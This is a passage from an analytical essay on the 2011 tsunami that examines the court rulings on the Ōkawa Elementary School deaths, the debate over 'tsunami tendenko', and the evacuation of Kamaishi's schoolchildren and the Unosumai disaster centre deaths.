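The Sendai District Court ruled for the plaintiffs in October 2016, based only on the teachers' conduct. According to Miyagi Prefecture's summary of the ruling, the court found no breach of duty before 15:30. By then the city car had passed, announcing that the tsunami was crossing the coastal pine woods and urging people to reach high ground. The court found that from that point the teachers foresaw a large tsunami reaching the school. They had about seven minutes left, and the hill was two minutes' walk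 away. The court awarded about 1.43 billion yen.

The committee, by contrast, thought it likely that the staff left as a precaution, prompted by the radio report at 15:32, without feeling that a tsunami was imminent. Their behaviour at this stage would be evidence of normalcy bias only if the committee was right, because they would still have been underestimating the danger as they set off. If the court was right, they understood the danger but chose the wrong place to go.

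In April 2018 the Sendai High Court dated the failure to almost a year before the tsunami. It ruled that the principal, the deputy head, the head of academic affairs and the city's education board had breached a duty to plan by the end of April 2010, when the school's manual was due. Japan's School Health and Safety Act requires every school to prepare one. The school's manual mentioned tsunamis, but it listed only "nearby vacant lots, parks, etc." as the refuge if the playground became dangerous, a phrase left over from an earlier edition.

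The court did not ask whether the defendants could have foreseen the magnitude 9.0 earthquake. It asked about the magnitude 8.0 earthquake behind the hazard map, and reasoned as follows:

1. The forecast tsunami would run up the river past the school, but at less than 3 m it would stay below the 5 m embankment.
2. The forecast ignored what the shaking would do to that embankment, although the same study expected very violent shaking there.
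3. A weaker earthquake in 1978 had already lowered the top of the embankment by about 80 cm at the worst point. Elsewhere in Japan, tsunamis had flooded land behind river embankments damaged by earthquakes in 1964, 1983 and 1993.
4. Only the embankment stood between the river and the school, so a tsunami from the assumed earthquake could have flooded it.

The court therefore did not accept the hazard map as an excuse. The map carried a note that areas outside the coloured zone might also flood, and the city's separate map for river floods showed the school under 0.5 to 1 m of water and unusable as a refuge. The court held that teachers must examine such information critically, since pupils have to follow their instructions. It also rejected the defence that local people believed the district was safe. Past tsunamis had spared the district, but engineers had since diverted the main river into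 the channel beside it. The court found that the school should have told residents their confidence was unfounded and planned the evacuation with them.

The court also relied on evidence that the principal had doubts. In February 2011 he asked a city official whether a tsunami could come over or through the embankment, and the official said that the calculations ruled it out. He then discussed with the deputy head and the head of academic affairs whether to evacuate to the second floor or the hill. They talked again on 9 March, after a strong earthquake two days before the great one. The principal said that the school would not withstand a tsunami of more than 5 m and that they would have to use the hill, but that the hill was steep, with poor footing, and they needed somewhere safer. They reached no decision either time. These conversations are strong evidence of what the three knew in March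 2011, but weaker evidence of what they could have foreseen in April 2010, the legally relevant date.

Hiromasa Suzuki (2018) discusses the refuge at issue in the appeal, the Bat Forest, in *自然災害からの避難と学校の責任* (Evacuation from natural disasters and the responsibility of schools). The Bat Forest was a gentle slope more than 20 m above sea level, where pupils had planted trees in 2007. The forest road leading to it began about 700 m from the school gate, and the way to that road ran through the triangle. On 11 March the children died on the first stretch of this route, which would probably have taken them to safety if they had followed it half an hour earlier.

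The High Court raised the damages to about 1.44 billion yen. On 10 October 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the city's and prefecture's appeal, making the ruling final. The five justices were unanimous but gave no specific reasons, according to *The Japan Times*. Legal scholars describe the High Court's approach as organisational negligence, because it placed the fault more in a system than in one person's decision. Shigeto Yonemura (2020), in *学校防災に関する安全確保義務と組織過失論* (The duty to ensure safety in school disaster prevention and the theory of organisational negligence), considers the theory unfinished and the question of who should be liable, and for what, still open.

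Other courts had been more lenient toward defendants who relied on hazard maps or flood forecasts. *津波裁判における浸水予測と複合被害に関する検討* (A study of flood forecasts and compound damage in tsunami lawsuits), by Nakashima, Hatano and colleagues (2020), compares ten cases. In Onagawa, bank staff had taken refuge on the bank's 10 m high roof. The courts held that the bank could not have foreseen the danger in advance, because the highest forecast water level was 5.9 m. In the case of a nursery school in Yamamoto, they held that flooding so far outside the forecast zone was unforeseeable before the earthquake. They reached the same conclusion about Nobiru Elementary School, in a city next to Ishinomaki, and treated a similar warning note on its map as a general caution. Nakashima and colleagues attribute the difference to the School Health and Safety Act, which imposes a more explicit duty than the disaster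 law at issue in the Nobiru case. They also doubt that every municipality could employ someone able to follow the engineering literature the High Court relied on. A teacher who trusted the map may therefore have fallen short of the legal duty without showing normalcy bias in the narrow sense.

### Weighing the explanations

The evidence for individual bias is strongest for the two senior staff in the playground. They had heard the principal doubt that the school could survive a 5 m tsunami, and the forecast for Miyagi was now 6 m. But the available evidence indicates that both raised the idea of going up the hill, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected nothing to happen. Normalcy bias fits the head of the residents' association better, although the map and the district's history supported his view.

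Much of the delay seems to have come between recognising the danger and deciding what to do about it. No one answered a teacher's question, and a bus driver could not get a decision. The principal was absent, and residents with no responsibility for the pupils had a say. Hirose's smoke experiment had already shown that people respond more slowly in a group than alone. The staff were also handing over children and preparing to receive evacuees. Officials asked about the gymnasium at 15:23, which may have made it seem more natural to stay.

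The staff had reason to fear the hillside, because aftershocks were continuing and the city's map put most of the playground in a debris-flow danger zone. Even so, some residents and surviving pupils took refuge on the hill that day. The *Ōita Gōdō Shimbun* (2026), in its review of a recent book on the case, quotes a memoir in which a bereaved parent recalls feeling sure that the children were safe there. Fear of the slope explains why the staff rejected the terraces behind the school, but not why they stayed in the playground when they could have taken the forest road.

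A plan with a named refuge would have settled most of these questions in advance. It would have helped whether or not the staff underestimated the danger, so the High Court did not need to decide if they had. But the lack of such a plan cannot explain the deaths by itself. The committee could confirm that the manuals mentioned tsunamis at only about half of Ishinomaki's 64 primary and lower secondary schools. Ōkawa was one of them, yet no other school lost nearly as many children. The lack of a named refuge probably did so much harm at Ōkawa because the nearest high ground looked dangerous, the map was reassuring and nobody made the decision.

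Ōkawa therefore disproves the simple account that nobody thought of a tsunami. It cannot show how much each cause contributed, because all the causes were present at once, or how common normalcy bias was, because the case is famous for its outcome. Schools elsewhere mostly kept their pupils alive. Naoki Katsube (2013), in *学校防災の課題* (Issues in school disaster prevention), cites an estimate by Takao Kazumi, later a member of the committee, that the casualty rate among children was about a quarter of the rate for all residents.

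## Kamaishi: Katada's tsunami teaching and how the schoolchildren escaped

More than 1,000 residents died or went missing in Kamaishi, an Iwate city of about 40,000 people, but only five of them were among the city's roughly 2,900 elementary and junior high school pupils. Newspapers called this the "miracle of Kamaishi". They credited the old saying *tsunami tendenko* and the lessons that Katada had been developing with the city's schools since 2004.

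### Tsunami tendenko

*Tendenko* is dialect for "separately". Fumio Yamashita, a tsunami historian who was nine when the 1933 tsunami struck, made the saying famous. His father ran for the hills without taking the boy's hand, and whenever his wife reproached him for it, he answered that it was *tendenko*. Kodama writes in *Tsunami-tendenko and morality in disaster situations* that the father had lost his mother in the 1896 tsunami because she stayed to save her baby daughter.

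Yamori (2012), in *Revisiting the concept of "tsunami tendenko"*, traces how this family story became a slogan. Yamashita told it at a symposium in 1990, a few disaster researchers took it up, and by 2003 it had reached the editorial page of a national newspaper. The word is older, since Yamashita's father had heard it from his grandfather.

The saying is meant to prevent *tomo-daore*, in which the rescuer dies along with the victim. Yamori cites a survey by the forecasting company Weathernews, which asked 3,298 survivors about themselves and collected 1,998 answers about people close to them who had died. Of the survivors, 23% had gone back into danger after reaching a refuge. Respondents said that 60% of the dead had done so, most often to look for family. But they were partly guessing about the dead. In the same survey, 59% of survivors admitted they had made no preparations, while respondents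 said this of only 16% of the dead. Yamori distrusts the figure for the dead. He suspects that people prefer to remember the dead as well prepared, and they may also prefer to remember them as having died for their families.

Few parents will flee to high ground if they think their child is waiting for them. Yamori therefore argues that the saying works only if relatives agree on it beforehand. Parent and child must each believe that the other will flee, and each must know that the other believes this. Kodama describes this problem as a "tsunami dilemma" between two separated relatives, A and B.

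| | A flees | A searches for B |
|---|---|---|
| **B flees** | Both probably live | B probably lives, A probably dies |
| **B searches for A** | A probably lives, B probably dies | Both probably die |

With these outcomes, fleeing is better whatever the other person does, so the table doesn't explain why a sensible person would search. It leaves out the relative who waits to be fetched. Katada recalled in the magazine Wedge that when his team asked Kamaishi pupils in 2006 what they would do if a big earthquake struck while they were home alone, most said they would call their mother or wait for their parents.

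### The objection that it abandons the weak

Kodama quotes a mayor who wondered whether it is right to teach children to run when they have a bedridden grandmother at home. Others doubt that anyone can follow the rule. A volunteer firefighter whose teammates died helping a bedridden woman said it is human nature to go when someone calls for help. In the three worst-hit prefectures, 254 volunteer firefighters died. Yamashita himself called *tendenko* a sad lesson, because it doesn't settle what to do about small children, frail old people and the disabled.

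Kodama replies on utilitarian grounds that the rule is right because more people live if everyone follows it. He applies it even to a parent who knows that a child cannot escape alone, and exempts only professional rescuers, because everyone else needs to be able to rely on them. It is unclear whether the exemption covers volunteers like the 254. He accepts that the rule may be very hard to follow, but points out that Yamashita's father did follow it.

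Cato and Oshitani (2025), in *Tsunami-tendenko follows the antiextinction principle, not utilitarianism*, accept the rule but not this defence of it. They argue that saving the most lives and minimising the risk that everyone dies are different aims, and that *tendenko* serves the second. Suppose a mother will certainly live if she runs alone, but her child will certainly die. If she carries the child, there is a 60% chance that both live and a 40% chance that both die. Carrying the child saves 1.2 lives on average and running alone saves one, so a utilitarian should tell her to carry the child. Only someone whose first aim is to keep the family from dying out would tell her to run alone.

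Yamori answers the charge of selfishness differently, arguing that people who flee also prompt others to flee. After two earthquakes in 2004, the harbour district of Owase, a city in western Japan, had the highest evacuation rate. The second highest was in a district that does not touch the sea but lies on the harbour residents' evacuation route. In an experiment in an underground shopping street, guides who took one or two people with them cleared the area more efficiently than guides who shouted and pointed to the exit. Yamori adds that the saying can ease survivors' guilt, since a grandmother who had always said "*tendenko*" would not have wanted her grandchild to come back for her.

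None of this helps the bedridden grandmother, and Yamori says he has no solution for people who cannot flee alone. In Kamaishi, a sceptical city councillor questioned the saying in October 2011, and officials replied that it did not mean saving only oneself. Oikawa (2017), in *Receptivity to the Concept of "Tsunami-tendenko"*, concluded from an internet survey that explaining the literal meaning accurately is not enough to keep people from calling the saying heartless, and that they also need to know its background.

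### What Katada taught

When Katada started working in Kamaishi, the children knew that tsunamis had repeatedly destroyed their city. The one in 1896 had killed 4,000 of its 6,500 people. But as Katada told the website Nippon.com in 2014, they said they would not flee, because a great breakwater protected the city and because "Grandpa and Dad don't".

Teachers were lukewarm at first because they were busy and many came from inland areas without tsunamis. According to Wedge, the head of the education board, who had experienced the destruction of the 1933 tsunami, closed every school for an afternoon so that teachers could attend a seminar. The children took their 2006 questionnaires home with a note asking parents whether they thought their child would survive the next tsunami.

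When an earthquake struck off the Kuril Islands that year, fewer than 10% of schoolchildren evacuated, according to the Consulate General of Japan in Atlanta's *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*. The schools then revised their plans for children on their way to or from school, and elementary schools came to spend 5 to 15 hours a year teaching about tsunamis. In March 2010, teachers completed a manual for all 14 elementary and junior high schools.

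Katada described the lessons in Wedge. Pupils drew maps showing their home, their route to school and places to take refuge. On the maps they wrote reminders to act at once, not to come back down, and not to feel safe far from the sea, since tsunamis run up rivers. In mathematics they worked out how long a wave would take to reach their house. Schools held drills at home time, in which outdoor loudspeakers broadcast earthquake warnings and residents helped the children escape. Junior high pupils trained with younger children and practised moving elderly people in two-wheeled carts.

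His three principles of evacuation each address a different cause of delay:

- **Do not trust assumptions.** This is aimed at people who feel safe because their house lies outside the flood zone on a hazard map. Katada put it bluntly in JFS's *The 'Miracle of Kamaishi'* (2013): "don't trust hazard maps".
- **Do the best you can in the situation.** Nobody knows straight after an earthquake how big the tsunami will be, so pupils should not wait to find out, or stop at the first refuge if they can go higher.
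- **Be the first to flee.** People who know they should leave are reluctant to do so while everyone else stays. Katada told pupils that if they ran, others would follow.

These principles do not address worry about relatives, so Katada added a version of *tendenko*. He had the children promise their parents that they would escape, and asked the parents to believe them and flee too.

Katada rejected two common kinds of disaster teaching, which Katada and Kanai (2016) call "threatening" and "knowledge-oriented" in *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity*. They argue for teaching an attitude, with an emphasis on children's independence. Katada's early conversations in Kamaishi support his case against teaching facts alone, because the children there already knew the history. His case against teaching through fear rests more on his view that children must decide for themselves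 to leave. When some became uneasy on hearing that the maps might be wrong, he told them that running worked for any tsunami.

### From the schools to the stonemason's yard

Kamaishi Higashi Junior High (222 pupils) and Unosumai Elementary (361) stood side by side about 1 km from the coast, outside the flood zone on the hazard map. Shigeru Toriyabe's *東日本大震災における釜石の奇跡と悲劇* (The miracle and tragedy of Kamaishi, 2018) gives the fullest account of the pupils' escape, based largely on newspaper reports.

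At the junior high school, the deputy head tried to order an evacuation over the loudspeakers, but the power was out. Members of the football club were already running and shouting that a tsunami was coming. Other pupils gathered in the yard, and teachers told them to follow. At 15:00 the elementary pupils were on the third floor of their undamaged building. A teacher saw the older children leaving and ordered the younger ones out too.

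About 15 minutes later both schools reached their designated evacuation site, a group home for the elderly 500 m to 1 km away, depending on the source. All the pupils were there, and the deputy head believed the tsunami would not come that far because the home was also outside the mapped flood zone. But the cliff behind it was crumbling. Toriyabe describes pupils afraid of the aftershocks and a boy who suggested going higher, while the consulate credits a local resident's advice for the decision to move on. The group set off for a care facility about 500 m further on, with older pupils leading younger ones by the hand and pushing nursery children in prams.

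On the way, the deputy head heard booming and saw the tsunami sweeping houses towards them. He shouted at the children to run. They passed the care facility and climbed another 500 m to a stonemason's yard. The tsunami engulfed the group home about 30 seconds after the pupils left, according to Sankei News' *Miracles of Kamaishi as a result of following 'Three principles of evacuation'* (2011). Staff there had seen the children go and moved the residents from the ground floor to the third, and all of them survived. The tsunami stopped at or just short of the care facility.

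The pupils were also lucky. The deputy head trusted the map, but a crumbling cliff got everyone moving again before they could see the water. At Ōkawa, fear of a hillside had helped to keep the children in the playground. The hill behind the Kamaishi schools was too steep for a large group, so the schools had already chosen a road that climbed gently and practised evacuating along it together. The road also continued uphill beyond the first refuge.

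The escape is a poor example of *tendenko* in the literal sense, because although the football players ran first, most pupils moved as a group and many helped someone slower. The saying better describes the parents, many of whom fled without looking for their children, according to Highlighting Japan's *Lessons from Disasters* (2013), a government magazine article based on an interview with Katada.

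### The Unosumai disaster prevention centre

Many adults in the same district also left soon after the earthquake, but they went to the Unosumai disaster prevention centre, a two-storey building 4.3 m above sea level that had opened in February 2010. The tsunami rose almost to the ceiling of the second floor. Rescuers found 34 survivors and 69 bodies.

At the families' request, the city set up a seven-member committee of inquiry that included the head of the families' association and the city's crisis manager. Its *釜石市鵜住居地区防災センターにおける東日本大震災津波被災調査報告書* (Report on the tsunami disaster at the Unosumai centre, 2014) gives a best estimate of 241 people in the building, of whom 207 died. The families and the city had reached this figure by listing the dead and missing from the surrounding blocks, adding others known to have gone to the centre, and removing anyone who had certainly been elsewhere.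 It is therefore probably too high, though it may miss people from further away. In 2012 the city had counted only people with some evidence of having been in the centre, which gave 163 people and 129 deaths.

The centre was not a designated evacuation site for tsunamis. The city had planned a branch office with a fire station, and changed it to a "disaster prevention centre" because that made it easier to borrow the money. To save money, the city built no stairs to the roof. At a meeting in 2007, a resident pointed out that past tsunamis had flooded the spot, and an official replied that the prefecture's simulation showed it staying dry.

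Neighbourhood leaders then began holding tsunami drills there, with the city's agreement, because they wanted more people to come and residents had complained of the cold at the outdoor sites. On 3 March 2011, eight days before the disaster, 101 people took part at the centre, more than at the shrine or the temple, the proper refuges. A year earlier, the head of the city office in the building had warned colleagues by email that people would have to leave it in a really big tsunami, but the city did nothing about it.

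Several survivors told investigators they had thought the centre was the official refuge. One woman knew the official refuge was the shrine, but went to the centre because the drills had used it and she felt safe with everyone there. A man who thought high ground was better in a big tsunami went along with the others. Some had heard the 3 m forecast and reasoned that the water could not reach the second floor. Normalcy bias may have played some part, but most of these people did what they had practised.

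The committee concluded that the deaths were avoidable and that the city bore a heavy responsibility. But according to Toriyabe, the Morioka District Court dismissed two families' claims in 2017, ruling that the city had publicised the proper evacuation sites and had no duty to add that the centre was not one of them. One family appealed, and the case was settled in July 2018.

The pupils had practised evacuating to a place that also flooded. They survived by leaving it, which they could do because they were on a road uphill and not inside a building with no way to the roof.

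### Did the teaching save the children?

About 0.17% of Kamaishi's pupils died. Counts of the city's dead and missing range from just over 1,000 to about 1,200, or 2.5 to 3% of the population. Most of this large gap probably has nothing to do with Katada. Ando and colleagues found that people aged 65 and over died at four times the rate of everyone younger. A fairer comparison is Kazumi's estimate that children's casualty rate was about a quarter of the overall rate.

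| Assumed death rate | Deaths among 2,900 pupils |
|---|---|
| The same as for all residents of Kamaishi | 73 to 87 |
| A quarter of that rate | 18 to 22 |
| Actual | 5 |

On this rough calculation, Kamaishi lost about 15 fewer pupils than expected, rather than 70 or 80. Even this difference is hard to interpret, because children at school survive or die in groups, as at Ōkawa. The tsunami left a car stuck in the third floor of Unosumai Elementary. If the pupils had stayed there, the city might have had one of the worst death rates among children on the coast, even though they had been taught the same lessons.

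Adult supervision also helped. All five pupils who died were either absent that day or had already gone home. But being at school is no protection in itself. At Ōkawa the children who left with relatives survived, while Kodama cites reports of pupils at other schools who died after staff handed them over to their parents. Survival depended on whether the adults in charge took the children uphill in time. In Kamaishi those adults had also been through the programme, so supervision and teaching partly overlap as explanations.

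The best evidence for the lessons comes from Kamaishi Elementary, near the port, where most pupils had already left for the day and had no teacher to lead them. The consulate says over 90% had gone home and Sankei News says 70%, but both report that every child survived. One boy helped his grandmother escape. Others were in a park that was a designated evacuation site, and went higher when they saw the force of the tsunami. However, nobody has compared the pupils with similar children who had not had the lessons, and some of the pupils may have lived above the water's reach.

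The comparison with 2006, when fewer than one in ten evacuated, is less useful because that earthquake was far away, while the shaking in 2011 was the most violent that almost anyone had felt. Also, much of what the public knows about the lessons' effects comes from Katada, who designed them.

The word "miracle" is hard to reconcile with what happened to adults in the same district. During the appeal over the centre, the presiding judge remarked that many people had died in a building named for disaster prevention, and that the city kindergarten next door had not put disaster education to use. According to the Reconstruction Agency's guide to memorial sites, a memorial museum in Unosumai now presents the stories of the centre and the schoolchildren side by side.

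Katada, too, had doubts about the word "miracle". He told Highlighting Japan that the children preferred "achievements of Kamaishi", since they had worked for the result, and that he was reluctant to call it a miracle when five children had died. By 2013 he was starting to accept the word because he thought it would help later generations remember what the children did.
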